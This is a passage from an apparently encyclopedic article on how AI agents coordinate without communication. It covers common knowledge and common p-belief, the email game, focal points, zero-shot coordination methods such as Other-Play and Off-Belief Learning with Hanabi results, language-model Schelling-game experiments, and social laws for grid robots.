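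### Acting at different times

In *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2024), Gonczarowski and Moses argue that the simultaneity requirement in the usual definition of common knowledge is unintended. They tie each agent's knowledge to an event in that agent's own history. Suppose a carrier pigeon always delivers its note, but takes between seven and eight hours. When releasing the pigeon, the sender knows that the recipient, on receiving the note, will know that the sender knew its content at release, and so on without end. The note's content is common knowledge in this sense, although hours pass between release and receipt.

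Gonczarowski and Moses proved that the content of a message becomes common knowledge in their sense if and only if the events co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either all of them happen, perhaps at different times, or none does. In one of their examples, a general learns around noon that conditions will be good for a joint attack at sundown, and sends an emissary who is certain to reach the other general in one to two hours. Each army needs an hour to prepare, and neither general has an accurate clock. Common knowledge in the usual sense would not arise before sundown. But the sender can start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the recipient when the emissary arrives. The attack is simultaneous because both generals can see the sun set.

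This does not help the two generals, whose messenger is unreliable. If a message may never arrive, sending it and receiving it do not co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses do not consider this a weakness, because in such cases the agents actually lose the benefits of common knowledge.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, independently developed a related idea, action-stamped common belief, in which each agent needs the right beliefs only while it is doing its own part. In their example, rescuers enter a collapsed building and brace the roof so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. The bracing makes leaving more dangerous, so the rescuers depend on the robot. They expect it within two or three hours, but it takes almost eight. By then, for all the robot knows, they have given up on it, so the group has no common belief in the usual sense. A robot that required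 one would refuse to start, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. But it is enough that the rescuers expected the robot to do its part when they braced the roof, and that the robot, when it starts, believes that they did theirs.

In that example, the commander tells the robot what the rescuers have done. Agents that send no messages can sometimes see what others have done. If one robot always leaves an empty trolley by a door and another always collects it the next morning, they can coordinate without knowing anything at the same time, as long as the trolley stays where it was left.

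### The email game

One might think that a large number of levels would be almost as good as common knowledge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that this can be wrong. In the encyclopedia's version of his email game, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner at whichever branch of a restaurant their favourite chef is working at that day. The chef is at branch A with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49. Anyone who goes to B alone has to pay a large parking fee. The payoffs, with Lizzi's first, are:

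| Lizzi goes to | Joanna goes to | Chef at A | Chef at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A | B | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |
| B | A | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only Lizzi finds out where the chef is. If the two cannot communicate, their best strategy is to always go to A, which gives each of them 1.02 on average. If the chef's location were common knowledge, each could get 2.

Lizzi and Joanna agree that Lizzi will email Joanna if and only if the chef is at B. Their computers automatically answer every message, including automatic replies, but each message has, say, a 1% chance of getting lost. We assume Lizzi goes to A when she knows the chef is there.

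- Joanna has received nothing. There is a 99% chance that the chef is at A, and Lizzi with him, so Joanna goes to A.
- The chef is at B, and Lizzi has sent her message but has received no answer. Either her message got lost, which had a probability of 0.01, or Joanna's answer did, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. So there is a 50.25% chance that Joanna has received nothing and is going to A. If Lizzi went to B, she would average about −1.02 at best, whereas A gives her 0. She goes to A.
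- Joanna has received Lizzi's message but no response to her own answer. It is slightly more likely than not that her answer got lost, in which case Lizzi is going to A. By the same calculation, Joanna goes to A too.

The argument continues in this way however many messages get through. Even if each has received 17, they both go to A, as if they had never communicated. Rubinstein himself did not expect people to behave this way.

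The automatic answers cause the problem. Without them, Lizzi would send one message and be 99% sure that Joanna had received it. Joanna would go to B if she received the message and to A if she did not, so going to B would give Lizzi 1.94 on average. Neither could do better by changing her plan. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved that agents can coordinate in this way if their confidence is high enough.

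Lizzi and Joanna could also keep the automatic answers and agree to ignore them. Lizzi would then be tempted to break the agreement whenever no answer came, since Joanna would probably be on her way to A. But this happens so rarely that, averaged over all cases, breaking the agreement would gain Lizzi only about 0.01. Designers who settle their agents' policies in advance can give up that gain and so avoid a problem that affects agents that recalculate after every message.

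### Common p-belief and the cost of acting alone

Monderer and Samet replaced knowledge with sufficiently strong belief. An agent p-believes a fact F if, given its information, it assigns F a probability of at least p. In symbols, Bᵢᵖ(F) is the set of worlds in which agent i p-believes F. The fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on without end.

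How high p must be depends on how much an agent could lose, as it did for the corridor robots that could stop. Suppose that each of two robots gets a payoff of 1 if both act, −L if it acts alone, and 0 if it abstains. If robot 1 thinks that robot 2 will act with probability q, its expected payoff from acting is q − L(1 − q), or (1 + L)q − L. It should therefore act only if q is at least L/(1 + L).

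| Cost of acting alone (L) | Belief needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

With L = 9, a robot that is 95% sure the other will act has an expected payoff of 0.5 from acting, while one that is 85% sure has an expected payoff of −0.5. In the email game, the payoff is 2 for going to B together and −4 for going there alone, which is the L = 2 case with every payoff doubled. Going to B is therefore worthwhile only for a player who is more than two thirds sure that the other will go. When Lizzi has had no answer, the chance that Joanna received her message is just under one half, which is below that threshold.

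The bell example shows how this works without messages. Suppose that each robot hears the bell with probability 0.95, independently of the other, and that neither ever hears a bell that has not rung. Whenever both robots have heard the bell, each is 95% sure that both have. A robot that is 95% sure of this is also at least 95% sure that both robots are 95% sure of it. The same step works at every level, so confidence stays at 95% or more instead of falling to 0.95² and eventually to nothing. The fact that both have heard the bell is therefore common 0.95-belief whenever it is true. The robots can both follow the rule of lifting when they hear the bell if L = 9, but not if L = 99.

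This is harder in larger groups. If ten robots must all lift, a robot that hears the bell can be only 63% sure that the other nine heard it. To reach 90%, each robot would have to hear the bell about 98.8% of the time. A bell that sometimes fails to ring does much less harm than robots that sometimes fail to hear it, because no robot lifts when the bell is silent.

Even a high common p-belief does not ensure that the agents act. If both robots hear the bell clearly but neither expects the other to treat it as a signal to lift, both should leave the panel alone. They still need a rule that links the signal to the action.

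### Do conventions need common knowledge?

Under Lewis's requirement, a robot cannot mistake the others for fixed programs. Nor can it make higher-level mistakes, such as wrongly thinking that the others mistake it for one. But such mistakes need not affect what the robots do. In the simple corridor game, a robot should keep right if it is more than 50% sure that the oncoming robot will. A robot that has passed hundreds of others on the right can become that confident by counting, without considering what they believe. It may not even need an expectation, since under some learning rules agents reach a convention just by repeating what has worked.

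Lederman goes further and denies that coordination requires common knowledge at all. On his view, the paradoxes of the generals and the email game arise because theorists assume common knowledge that everyone is rational. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is generally false of real people. If Lizzi thinks it likely enough that Joanna will simply go to B after a few messages, without working through the argument, then Lizzi should go to B too. The same could be true of robots if some manufacturers program theirs to act on the first message. Richmond Thomason objects to the notion of rationality that Lederman relies on, and thinks a better account would come from studying how people deliberate and form shared attitudes.

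A theorem by Friedenberg and Halpern partly reconciles the two sides. If, in every situation that could arise, each agent does its part only if it believes the others will do theirs when they should, then all the higher levels of action-stamped common belief follow, although no agent has to think about them. Designers can therefore concentrate on the simple expectation. But it has to guide every agent in the group, so designers still have to find out how other manufacturers' agents decide when to act.

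Agents may fail to coordinate even when each knows that enough others are willing to act. The political scientist Michael Chwe showed this with a model of people deciding whether to join a revolt. Four people are each willing to take part if at least three of the four do. They stand in a square, and each knows whether their two neighbours are willing, but not whether the person opposite is. Everyone therefore knows that at least three people are willing, yet nobody acts. Person 1, for example, does not know whether person 3, who stands opposite, is willing. If person 3 were not, persons 2 and 4 would each know of only one other willing person and would stay at home, so person 1 does not risk acting. If three of the four all knew about one another, and knew that they did, those three would act.

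The case for common knowledge, or something close to it, is therefore strongest for tasks like Chwe's revolt or lifting the panel, where an agent must commit before it sees what the others do and loses heavily if they hold back. When one agent completes work that another has begun, each needs the right beliefs only when its turn comes. Expectations drawn from experience, or plain habit, are enough for an established rule such as keeping right, at least while mistakes do little harm and the agents meet often.

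Changing an established rule is harder than following it. If the building manager tells the robots to keep left from midnight, their past meetings still lead them to expect others to keep right. A robot that receives the new rule in a private download should switch only if it thinks the oncoming robot has probably switched too, so it needs some reason to believe that the others were due to receive the same download and will act on it.

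## Coordinating with no precedent

A robot that has passed hundreds of others on the right has good reason to expect the next one to keep right. Agents facing a new kind of situation have no such record, but people can often coordinate without one. Schelling described a game in which two people who cannot communicate each write down "heads" or "tails", and both win if they write the same word. The payoffs are the same for both words, so a theory that considers only payoffs predicts that they will match half the time. According to Sugden, substantial majorities in experiments write "heads". If 80% of people write "heads", two people picked at random match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

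"Heads" is a focal point, an option that people pick because it stands out to all of them. Focal points help even more when there are many options. Two people who each choose a whole number from 1 to 100 at random match 1% of the time. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. If everyone picked one of those three, each equally often, two people would match a third of the time.

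Lewis explained this with expectations. People may pick the option that stands out as a last resort, because they expect others to pick it, or because they expect others to expect it. Schelling made the stronger claim that players should use the details that make an option stand out, because people who follow a theory of correct play ought to do at least as well as people without one. As Sugden reads him, a good principle has to serve a player's interests both when the others behave as they actually do and when they follow the same principle. A robot that has to coordinate with people therefore needs to know what people actually choose, which it cannot work out from the payoffs alone.

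### When nothing tells the options apart

Sometimes agents share no names for their options. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller, 1990) models this case. The players meet repeatedly and see what happened in earlier rounds, but they cannot tell symmetric options apart until their own play has made those options different.

Suppose two agents face three identical levers and win if they pull the same one. In the first round they can only choose at random, so they match with probability one third. If they match, both can pull that lever again. If they don't, exactly one lever remains that neither has pulled. Both can identify it without a name, so they can be sure of matching in the second round. With only two levers, a mismatch doesn't single out either lever, because the one each agent calls "mine" is the one the other calls "yours". The best they can do is to stay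 or switch with probability one half each, as the blocked robots in the corridor did, until they match. The agents may therefore take longer to coordinate on two levers than on three.

The economist Michael Bacharach developed variable frame theory in the 1990s. In this theory, an agent can choose only among options it can describe, and agents may notice different features. An agent that has noticed only colours can choose "the red one" or "any of them", but not "the scratched one".

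For example, suppose two robots must go to the same crate out of ten. Both can see that two crates are red and eight are grey. One grey crate also has a small dent, which each robot independently notices with probability 0.6. A robot that has not noticed the dent should pick one of the red crates, since this gives it a 50% chance of matching another robot that does the same. A robot that has noticed the dent might prefer the dented crate because it is unique. If the other robot would also go there whenever it noticed the dent, the chance of a match is 60%.

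The pair would do better to ignore the dent. Both robots notice it 36% of the time and then always match. Neither notices it 16% of the time, and they then match half the time. In the remaining 48% of cases, only one notices it and they go to different crates. Their success rate is therefore 0.36 + 0.08 = 44%, compared with 50% if they always went for a red crate. Using the dent is better only if each robot notices it more than two thirds of the time. But if the robots have the same sensors and always notice the dent together, the cases where only one notices it disappear, and they would succeed 80% of the time.

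### Scoring options by how much they stand out

Designers can also build a search for focal points into their agents. Sarit Kraus, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Maier Fenster developed algorithms for this in *Exploiting Focal Points Among Alternative Solutions* (2000). Aharon and colleagues use four principles from that work to classify choices. An option can stand out because it is unique in some respect, lies in the middle, or lies at an extreme. The fourth principle, which they call uniqueness complement, roughly covers an option that stands out because it lacks what marks the others.

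A simple algorithm of this kind could score each option by how rare its features are. Suppose there are four crates. Crates 1 and 2 are small and red, crate 3 is large and red, and crate 4 is small and blue. For each feature, a crate gets one point divided by the number of crates that have it. Crates 1 and 2 score 1/3 for size and 1/3 for colour, or 2/3 in total. Crate 3 scores 1 for size and 1/3 for colour, and crate 4 scores 1/3 for size and 1 for colour, so they tie at 4/3. If one manufacturer counts colour double and another counts size double, their robots will go to different crates every time.

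The algorithm narrows four candidates to two, but its designers still have to agree on which features matter most. This is easier than agreeing about every set of crates the robots might encounter. The algorithm also requires all the robots to perceive the same features, as in Bacharach's theory.

### Private conventions and the lever game

Many agents today learn by trial and error. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. This has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but it can fail badly when agents have to cooperate with partners they didn't train with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive a reward, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers,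 they get nothing.

At the start of training, the two copies pull levers at random. Suppose they match on lever 4 slightly more often than on the others. The reward makes both more likely to pull lever 4, so they match there more often and get more reward, until they pull nothing else. In another run, with different random numbers, the copies may settle on lever 7. Each run ends with a perfect score of 1.0, so the designers have no reason to suspect a problem. But an agent from the first run and an agent from the second always score zero when paired.

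Cross-play tests agents with partners from separate training runs. If each run settles on one of the nine levers at random, two agents from different runs match one time in nine and average 0.11. Agents that pull the odd lever always match and get 0.9. Hu and colleagues trained agents from 30 random starting points, and the results agreed with this calculation. They point out that agents trained through self-play to maximize the team score would never choose the odd lever, although it is the best choice with an unfamiliar partner.

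An agent can prefer the odd lever even if it has little confidence that its partner will pull it. Let q be the probability that the partner pulls the odd lever, and suppose the partner otherwise picks one of the other nine levers at random. The odd lever then has an expected payoff of 0.9q and any other lever has (1 − q)/9, so the odd lever is better when q is above about 11%.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play as the learning rule independent designers should agree on when they don't know which tasks their agents will face and have no shared names for the options. It trains an agent to do well with a partner that follows the same policy but may have relabelled the task.

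A relabelling is a symmetry if it leaves the task itself unchanged, including the rewards, what each agent observes and what follows from each action. Let Φ be the set of all symmetries, π¹ and π² the policies of the two players, and J the total reward they can expect. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead looks for

π* = arg max E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random from Φ, E is the average over these draws, and φ(π²) is the second policy after relabelling.

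In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers is a symmetry, so there are 9! (362,880) symmetries, all of which leave the 0.9 lever fixed. A policy of pulling lever 4 scores 1.0 in self-play, but its Other-Play score is only 1/9 because relabelling makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine. More generally, a policy that pulls the 0.9 lever with probability x scores 0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9 in Other-Play. This is about 0.25 at x = 0.5 and peaks at 0.9 when x = 1.

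Designers can use an ordinary self-play program and randomly relabel the options separately for each agent in every training game. Neither agent can then rely on an option's name, because the name refers to a different option for its partner.

Other-Play avoids conventions that depend on arbitrary labels, but this can be a disadvantage when the agents share labels. In the corridor game, swapping left and right is a symmetry, so under Other-Play "always keep right" averages zero, scoring 1 half the time and −1 the other half. No other policy does better in a single move. Two designers who can both use the word "right" could get 1 every time by agreeing on it. Schelling's players succeeded with "heads" because they also shared a label.

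The method also requires a list of the symmetries, which Hu and colleagues assumed the designers would supply. Listing them is easy for ten levers but may be hard for a busy road. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, note that an existing algorithm can learn symmetries but finds only approximate ones and may miss some.

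Even a complete list may leave several best policies that are incompatible with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds. In each round the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. They have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan guarantees a match in the second round. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

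Both plans are optimal under Other-Play, with an average total of 0.5. The first round contributes nothing on average, but half the time the players succeed in it and are then sure to earn 1 in the second. If one agent repeats and the other switches, however, they always fail in the second round after succeeding in the first, and their average total is −0.5. In the experiments, training produced the two plans about equally often, so agents from separate runs averaged about zero, the same as if they had tossed coins in both rounds. This is a small version of the problem of precedent, since both agents' plans build on the first success, but one does so by repeating and the other by switching.

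Treutlein and colleagues repaired Other-Play with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several agents, scores them with the same fixed function, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With up to 32 candidates, the resulting agents came close to the best possible cross-play score. The researchers proved that this solves the problem as they had formalised it, but they were not satisfied, because a shared arbitrary function is the kind of prior agreement that Other-Play was meant to avoid. They suggested letting designers share general ideas about learning, but not code or random numbers. A preference for simple plans might then favour repeating over switching, though they admit that the line between a general idea and an implementation detail is vague.

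Separate companies would also write their own versions of the algorithm. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in Yokai, a cooperative card game. They built 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as network design and learning rate, and discarded the 11 that played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions and tested them in only one game, and different companies might interpret the method in more varied ways.

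### Off-Belief Learning

Agents can also develop private conventions by giving meanings to each other's actions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light without losing any reward, or leave it off. She can also give up 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob earns them a shared reward of 10 if he guesses correctly, loses them 10 if he guesses wrong, and earns them 0.5 if he declines to guess.

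In self-play, the agents learn to use the light as a code and get 10. Some runs settle on "light on means cat" and others on "light on means dog". Agents from separate runs get 10 if their codes happen to agree and −10 if they don't, so they average about zero. Removing the barrier would guarantee 10 − 5 = 5 with any sensible partner.

Off-Belief Learning finds this solution by separating the past from the future. The agent learns a policy π₁ that would be best if everyone had followed some other policy π₀ until now and everyone followed π₁ from now on. Let h be what the agent has observed so far. The agent values its position at

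V(h) = E[V₁(s)],

where s is a possible full history that fits h, drawn with the probability it would have if everyone had followed π₀, and V₁(s) is the reward to expect from then on if everyone follows π₁.

In the simplest version, π₀ is completely random. Bob then treats the light as if Alice had switched it at random, so he infers nothing about the animal from it. Guessing would earn zero on average, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5. Alice can anticipate that using the light would earn them 0.5, compared with 1 for ending the game and 5 for removing the barrier, so she removes the barrier. She can count on Bob to guess correctly once he sees the animal because he plays sensibly from then on. If she instead expected Bob to continue at random, as in the simplest models of step-by-step reasoning about others, she would end the game for 1.

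Hu and colleagues call the result a grounded policy, which relies only on facts that the game reveals. They proved that the method has only one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed level of randomness in the agents' choices. Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible agents, and designers don't have to list any symmetries.

Designers can then repeat the process with π₁ in place of the random policy. A level-2 agent assumes that past actions came from a level-1 agent, which acts sensibly and shares useful facts. If its partner avoids a move that looked promising, the agent can infer that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. Further levels add more of this reasoning, and all the runs should add it in the same way.

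The uniqueness result covers only games in which players take turns. If players move at the same time, designers have to order the moves and hide the first from the second player. The lever game shows that this can work badly. A level-1 agent that moves second treats the first move as a random pull among ten levers, so it expects 0.1 from each 1.0 lever and 0.09 from the 0.9 lever. It therefore chooses at random among the nine 1.0 levers. The agent that moves first expects this and does the same, so they match one time in nine, and further levels do not help. Other-Play solves this game easily, which suggests that neither method is a general replacement for the other.

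### Scores in Hanabi

Researchers have tested these methods mainly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives one of a limited number of hints. A hint reveals all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. The players try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. Since hints are scarce, experienced players use conventions to convey more than the hint's literal meaning. A player who hints "green", for example, may mean that the green card is safe to play now.

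*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for AI and found that learned policies tended to be extremely brittle with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues then measured how much Other-Play helped, using random permutations of the five colours as its symmetries. These are average scores for two players from the papers on Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and high entropy:

| Training method | Year | Self-play | Cross-play |
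|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 2020 | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with the same extra task | 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 2021 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 2021 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Self-play with a small bonus for randomness | 2025 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Self-play with a larger bonus for randomness | 2025 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

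The papers used different networks and training set-ups, so small differences between years mean little. But the 2020 results show that self-play scores can be very misleading. All three methods scored about 24 with their own training partners, while their cross-play scores ranged from 2.52 to 22.07. Part of the improvement came from the extra task, in which agents had to predict whether their own cards were playable. This task raised cross-play scores by more than Other-Play did alone, perhaps because it made agents pay attention to facts about the cards.

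The level-1 score from 2021 indicates how far a player can get without conventions, since level-1 agents use only what a hint literally reveals. Conventions and inferences about the partner add about three points.

The best results from 2025 came from a simpler change. Many training programs give agents a small bonus for keeping their choices random, to encourage exploration. Forkel and colleagues raised this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, a large enough bonus always leads to the same policy, which breaks none of the task's symmetries. After training, the agents take their most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, the best version scored 24.46 in cross-play, compared with 24.30 for the best earlier specialised method. There is little room left for improvement with two players, because some decks make a perfect score impossible. With five players,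 the difference was between scores of 0.32 and 23.59.

Self-play therefore need not produce incompatible agents. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) also reports a self-play agent that scored about as well with partners from other training runs as with itself. But a high bonus for randomness does not work in every game. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where removing the barrier lowers the payoff by 8, the best safe result is 10 − 8 = 2. With enough randomness to prevent private codes, Alice cannot rely on Bob to guess correctly even when he sees the animal, so she ends the game for a payoff of 1. In Yokai, agents became compatible only when the bonus was so large that they could no longer learn to play well.

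High cross-play scores are also weak evidence of how well agents will play with people. In the Other-Play experiment, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75, and one with a strong self-play agent, averaging 9.15. Level 4 of Off-Belief Learning scored 16.76 with a program trained to imitate human games, twice Other-Play's score but seven points below its own score in cross-play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers a more demanding test, with simulated partners based on more than 100,000 human games.

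Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured conventions directly. They calculated the exact probability that a play would fail, given the hints the player had received and the cards in view. Players who succeed more often than this probability allows must be getting extra information from conventions. On the conventions that humans and Off-Belief Learning agents both use, humans did no better than level 2 agents, so higher levels may add inferences that human partners do not make. Both humans and agents relied on conventions most in the middle of the game, but humans also used them earlier and later than the agents did.

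### Language models in Schelling games

Language models learn from human writing, so they might recognise human focal points. Different models also learn from much the same writing, which could help them coordinate with one another.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested 16 models and 301 people with twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some simply had to give a valid answer. Others were told to match another participant of the same kind, or to avoid matching one. The researchers asked each model every question 50 times under each instruction and calculated how often two answers agreed:

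| Instruction | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Try to match | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Try to differ | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Different models thus picked the same option about half the time when they tried to, well above the human rate but far from reliable. Much of this agreement came from similar habits, since they agreed 37% of the time even when they had no reason to. But the models also adjusted to the task. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when any number would do and 78.8% when they had to match. When they had to match on a letter, about half their answers were "e", the most common letter in English.

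The same similarity is a problem when agents should spread out, for example over several charging stations. Copies of one model collided in 27% of cases on average. Copies of Gemma3-27B agreed about as often when they were supposed to match (92%) as when they were supposed to differ (93%). Models from different developers collided much less often, though still more often than people.

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In their main comparison, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones. On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose options that were central in some way, whereas people drew on a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification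 and then chose the first option listed, even though the researchers had shuffled the list. Asking the models for the option most salient to humans had little effect, but asking for the most culturally relevant one raised their agreement to the human level or above.

Agents find it easier to name the same famous city than to choose the same code. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models the cat-and-dog game and told them their partners had been developed independently. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no real reason to prefer either code, but used "light on" for the cat. GPT-5.2 treated "light on means dog" as the natural convention and guessed wrong. Gemini chose its code consistently enough to succeed with copies of itself, but different models playing together scored well below the 5 points they could have had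 by removing the barrier.

If p is the probability that both agents use the same code, signalling with the light has an expected payoff of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. This exceeds the 5 from removing the barrier only if p is above 75%. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of one model agreed 72% of the time. Even if the agents agreed on a code that often, they would average 4.4 by signalling, so they should still remove the barrier.

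Stronger models were not consistently better at this. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the barrier, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy could also make it do worse. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 75% of cases without this information but in only about 5% with it, when it instead turned on the light for both animals and so gave its partner no useful signal.

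Names can help agents coordinate, but they can also introduce a second focal point that competes with the first. When Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs for the game, many paired the options in alphabetical order, with "cat" before "dog" and "off" before "on" or the reverse, depending on whether they treated the light as a word or as a 0 and a 1. In German the animals would switch places, because "Hund" comes before "Katze". In another game, the programs could choose a lever with a payoff of 1.01, slightly higher than the others, or one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either choice is reasonable and would work if every program made it.

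Hayler and colleagues then tried a remedy similar to Other-Play, but in plain language. They added a short instruction to each model's prompt to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, such as a code that could be swapped for an equivalent one. The models then consistently removed the barrier. When the models chose their moves directly, the instruction reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped less with the programs the models wrote, which often failed to handle unusual cases. Developers would have to agree on such an instruction in advance, but they would not need to foresee each task or list its symmetries. The instruction also made the models choose the safe option too often in games where they could have established a convention as they played.

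## Social laws designed in advance

A social law restricts agents' choices before they meet, as did the instruction that made language models avoid arbitrary codes. It gives all agents the same prohibitions, whereas agents that rely on a focal point must all notice the same thing. Shoham and Tennenholtz built a formal model of social laws, and later researchers wrote programs that check a law or search for one.

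### A law as a list of forbidden actions

In the model, each agent is in one of a finite number of states, and all agents choose their actions at the same time. A law lists, for each action, the condition under which agents must not take it. For example, a law might forbid a robot to enter a junction when another robot is already there. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume, only for convenience, that all agents have the same possible states and actions and must obey the same law.

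The result of an agent's action depends on what the other agents do, which it cannot know in advance. A social law reduces this uncertainty. Let T(s, a, L) be the set of states an agent might end up in if it takes action a in state s while everyone obeys law L. If L forbids a in s, the set is empty. If another law L′ forbids everything L forbids and more, then T(s, a, L′) is a subset of T(s, a, L) and may be smaller.

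The designer also chooses some focal states (unrelated to focal points), states an agent may have to start from or reach. A law is useful if an agent can get from any focal state to any other with a plan that uses only allowed actions and succeeds whatever the other agents do within the law.

Suppose a corridor joins rooms X and Y, which are both focal states. Without a law, a robot that leaves X may reach Y or may meet another robot head-on, so no plan is sure to work. If the law bans robots from the corridor, they never collide there, but they never reach Y either. If it bans them only from the left-hand side, every robot that sets out can arrive. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent with fewer plans. Moses and Tennenholtz, in *Artificial Social Systems*, call the search for a good compromise the golden mean problem. A convention, as Shoham and Tennenholtz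 define it, is at the strict extreme because it allows only one action in each state.

### Robots on a grid

The main example has m robots on an n by n grid of squares, like the aisles of a warehouse. In each time step, a robot can move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is. Robots receive new destinations at random times, and two robots collide if they are on the same square.

Traffic Law 1 is for robots with no sensors. They all keep moving along one closed route, which goes up the right-hand column and then snakes back down through the rest of the grid, row by row. Since every robot advances one square per step, the distances between them never change, so they never collide. The route passes through every square, so each robot eventually reaches its goal, but this can take on the order of n² steps on an n by n grid. If the grid is 100 by 100, a robot whose goal is the square just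 behind it must travel 9,999 steps.

Traffic Law 2 is much faster, but the robots must be able to detect others one square away. Its main rules are:

- The designer lays a coarser grid over the original one, with cells 2m squares wide. The lines of the coarse grid are one-way lanes. Rows alternate between right and left, and columns between down and up.
- Where two lanes cross, robots go in order of arrival. If two arrive together, the one on the column goes.
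- A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the lanes and enters the cell that contains its goal.
- Inside a cell, robots follow a prescribed pattern that lets them reach every square while keeping earlier arrivals ahead of later ones. Near the entrance, each robot makes one long stop of slightly more than 2n steps.

Under this law, a robot takes about t + 2n steps to reach a goal it could reach in t steps on an empty grid. If t equals n, the trip takes about three times as long. The extra 2n steps come from the long stop, which gives other robots time to finish. A robot can switch off while it waits, so on long trips it uses little more energy than it would alone.

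The guarantee holds only if the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n, the grid's width in squares. If the limit is exactly √n, the 100 robots planned for the Stanford building would need a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 squares. Doubling the number of robots would require a grid four times as wide.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also described laws for other conditions. Traffic Law 3 drops the long stop, and doing so is worthwhile if robots can restart quickly. If the first move after a stop takes c steps, a trip takes about ct. Traffic Law 5 allows more robots and needs no sensors. Robots leave a corner at the bottom right, take any shortest path to the top left, and return along the top and right-hand edges. Each step toward the top left takes a robot one square further from the starting corner, so robots that left at different times are always at different distances from it and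 cannot meet. A full lap takes about 4n steps, but a robot with several destinations may need more than one lap.

The last column gives the approximate time for n = 10,000, t = 10,000 and c = 1.5:

| Law | Sensors | Number of robots | Time to reach a goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Law 1 | None | Fewer than n | Up to about n² | 100,000,000 |
| Traffic Law 2 | One square | On the order of √n | About t + 2n | 30,000 |
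| Traffic Law 3 | One square | On the order of √n | About ct | 15,000 |
| Traffic Law 5 | None | Fewer than n | Up to 4n | 40,000 |

The figures leave out smaller terms, which can matter on small grids, but they still show how much the best law depends on the robots' hardware. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots that accelerate quickly and cheaply might be more valuable than a sophisticated communication scheme.

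### Why "give way to the right" can deadlock

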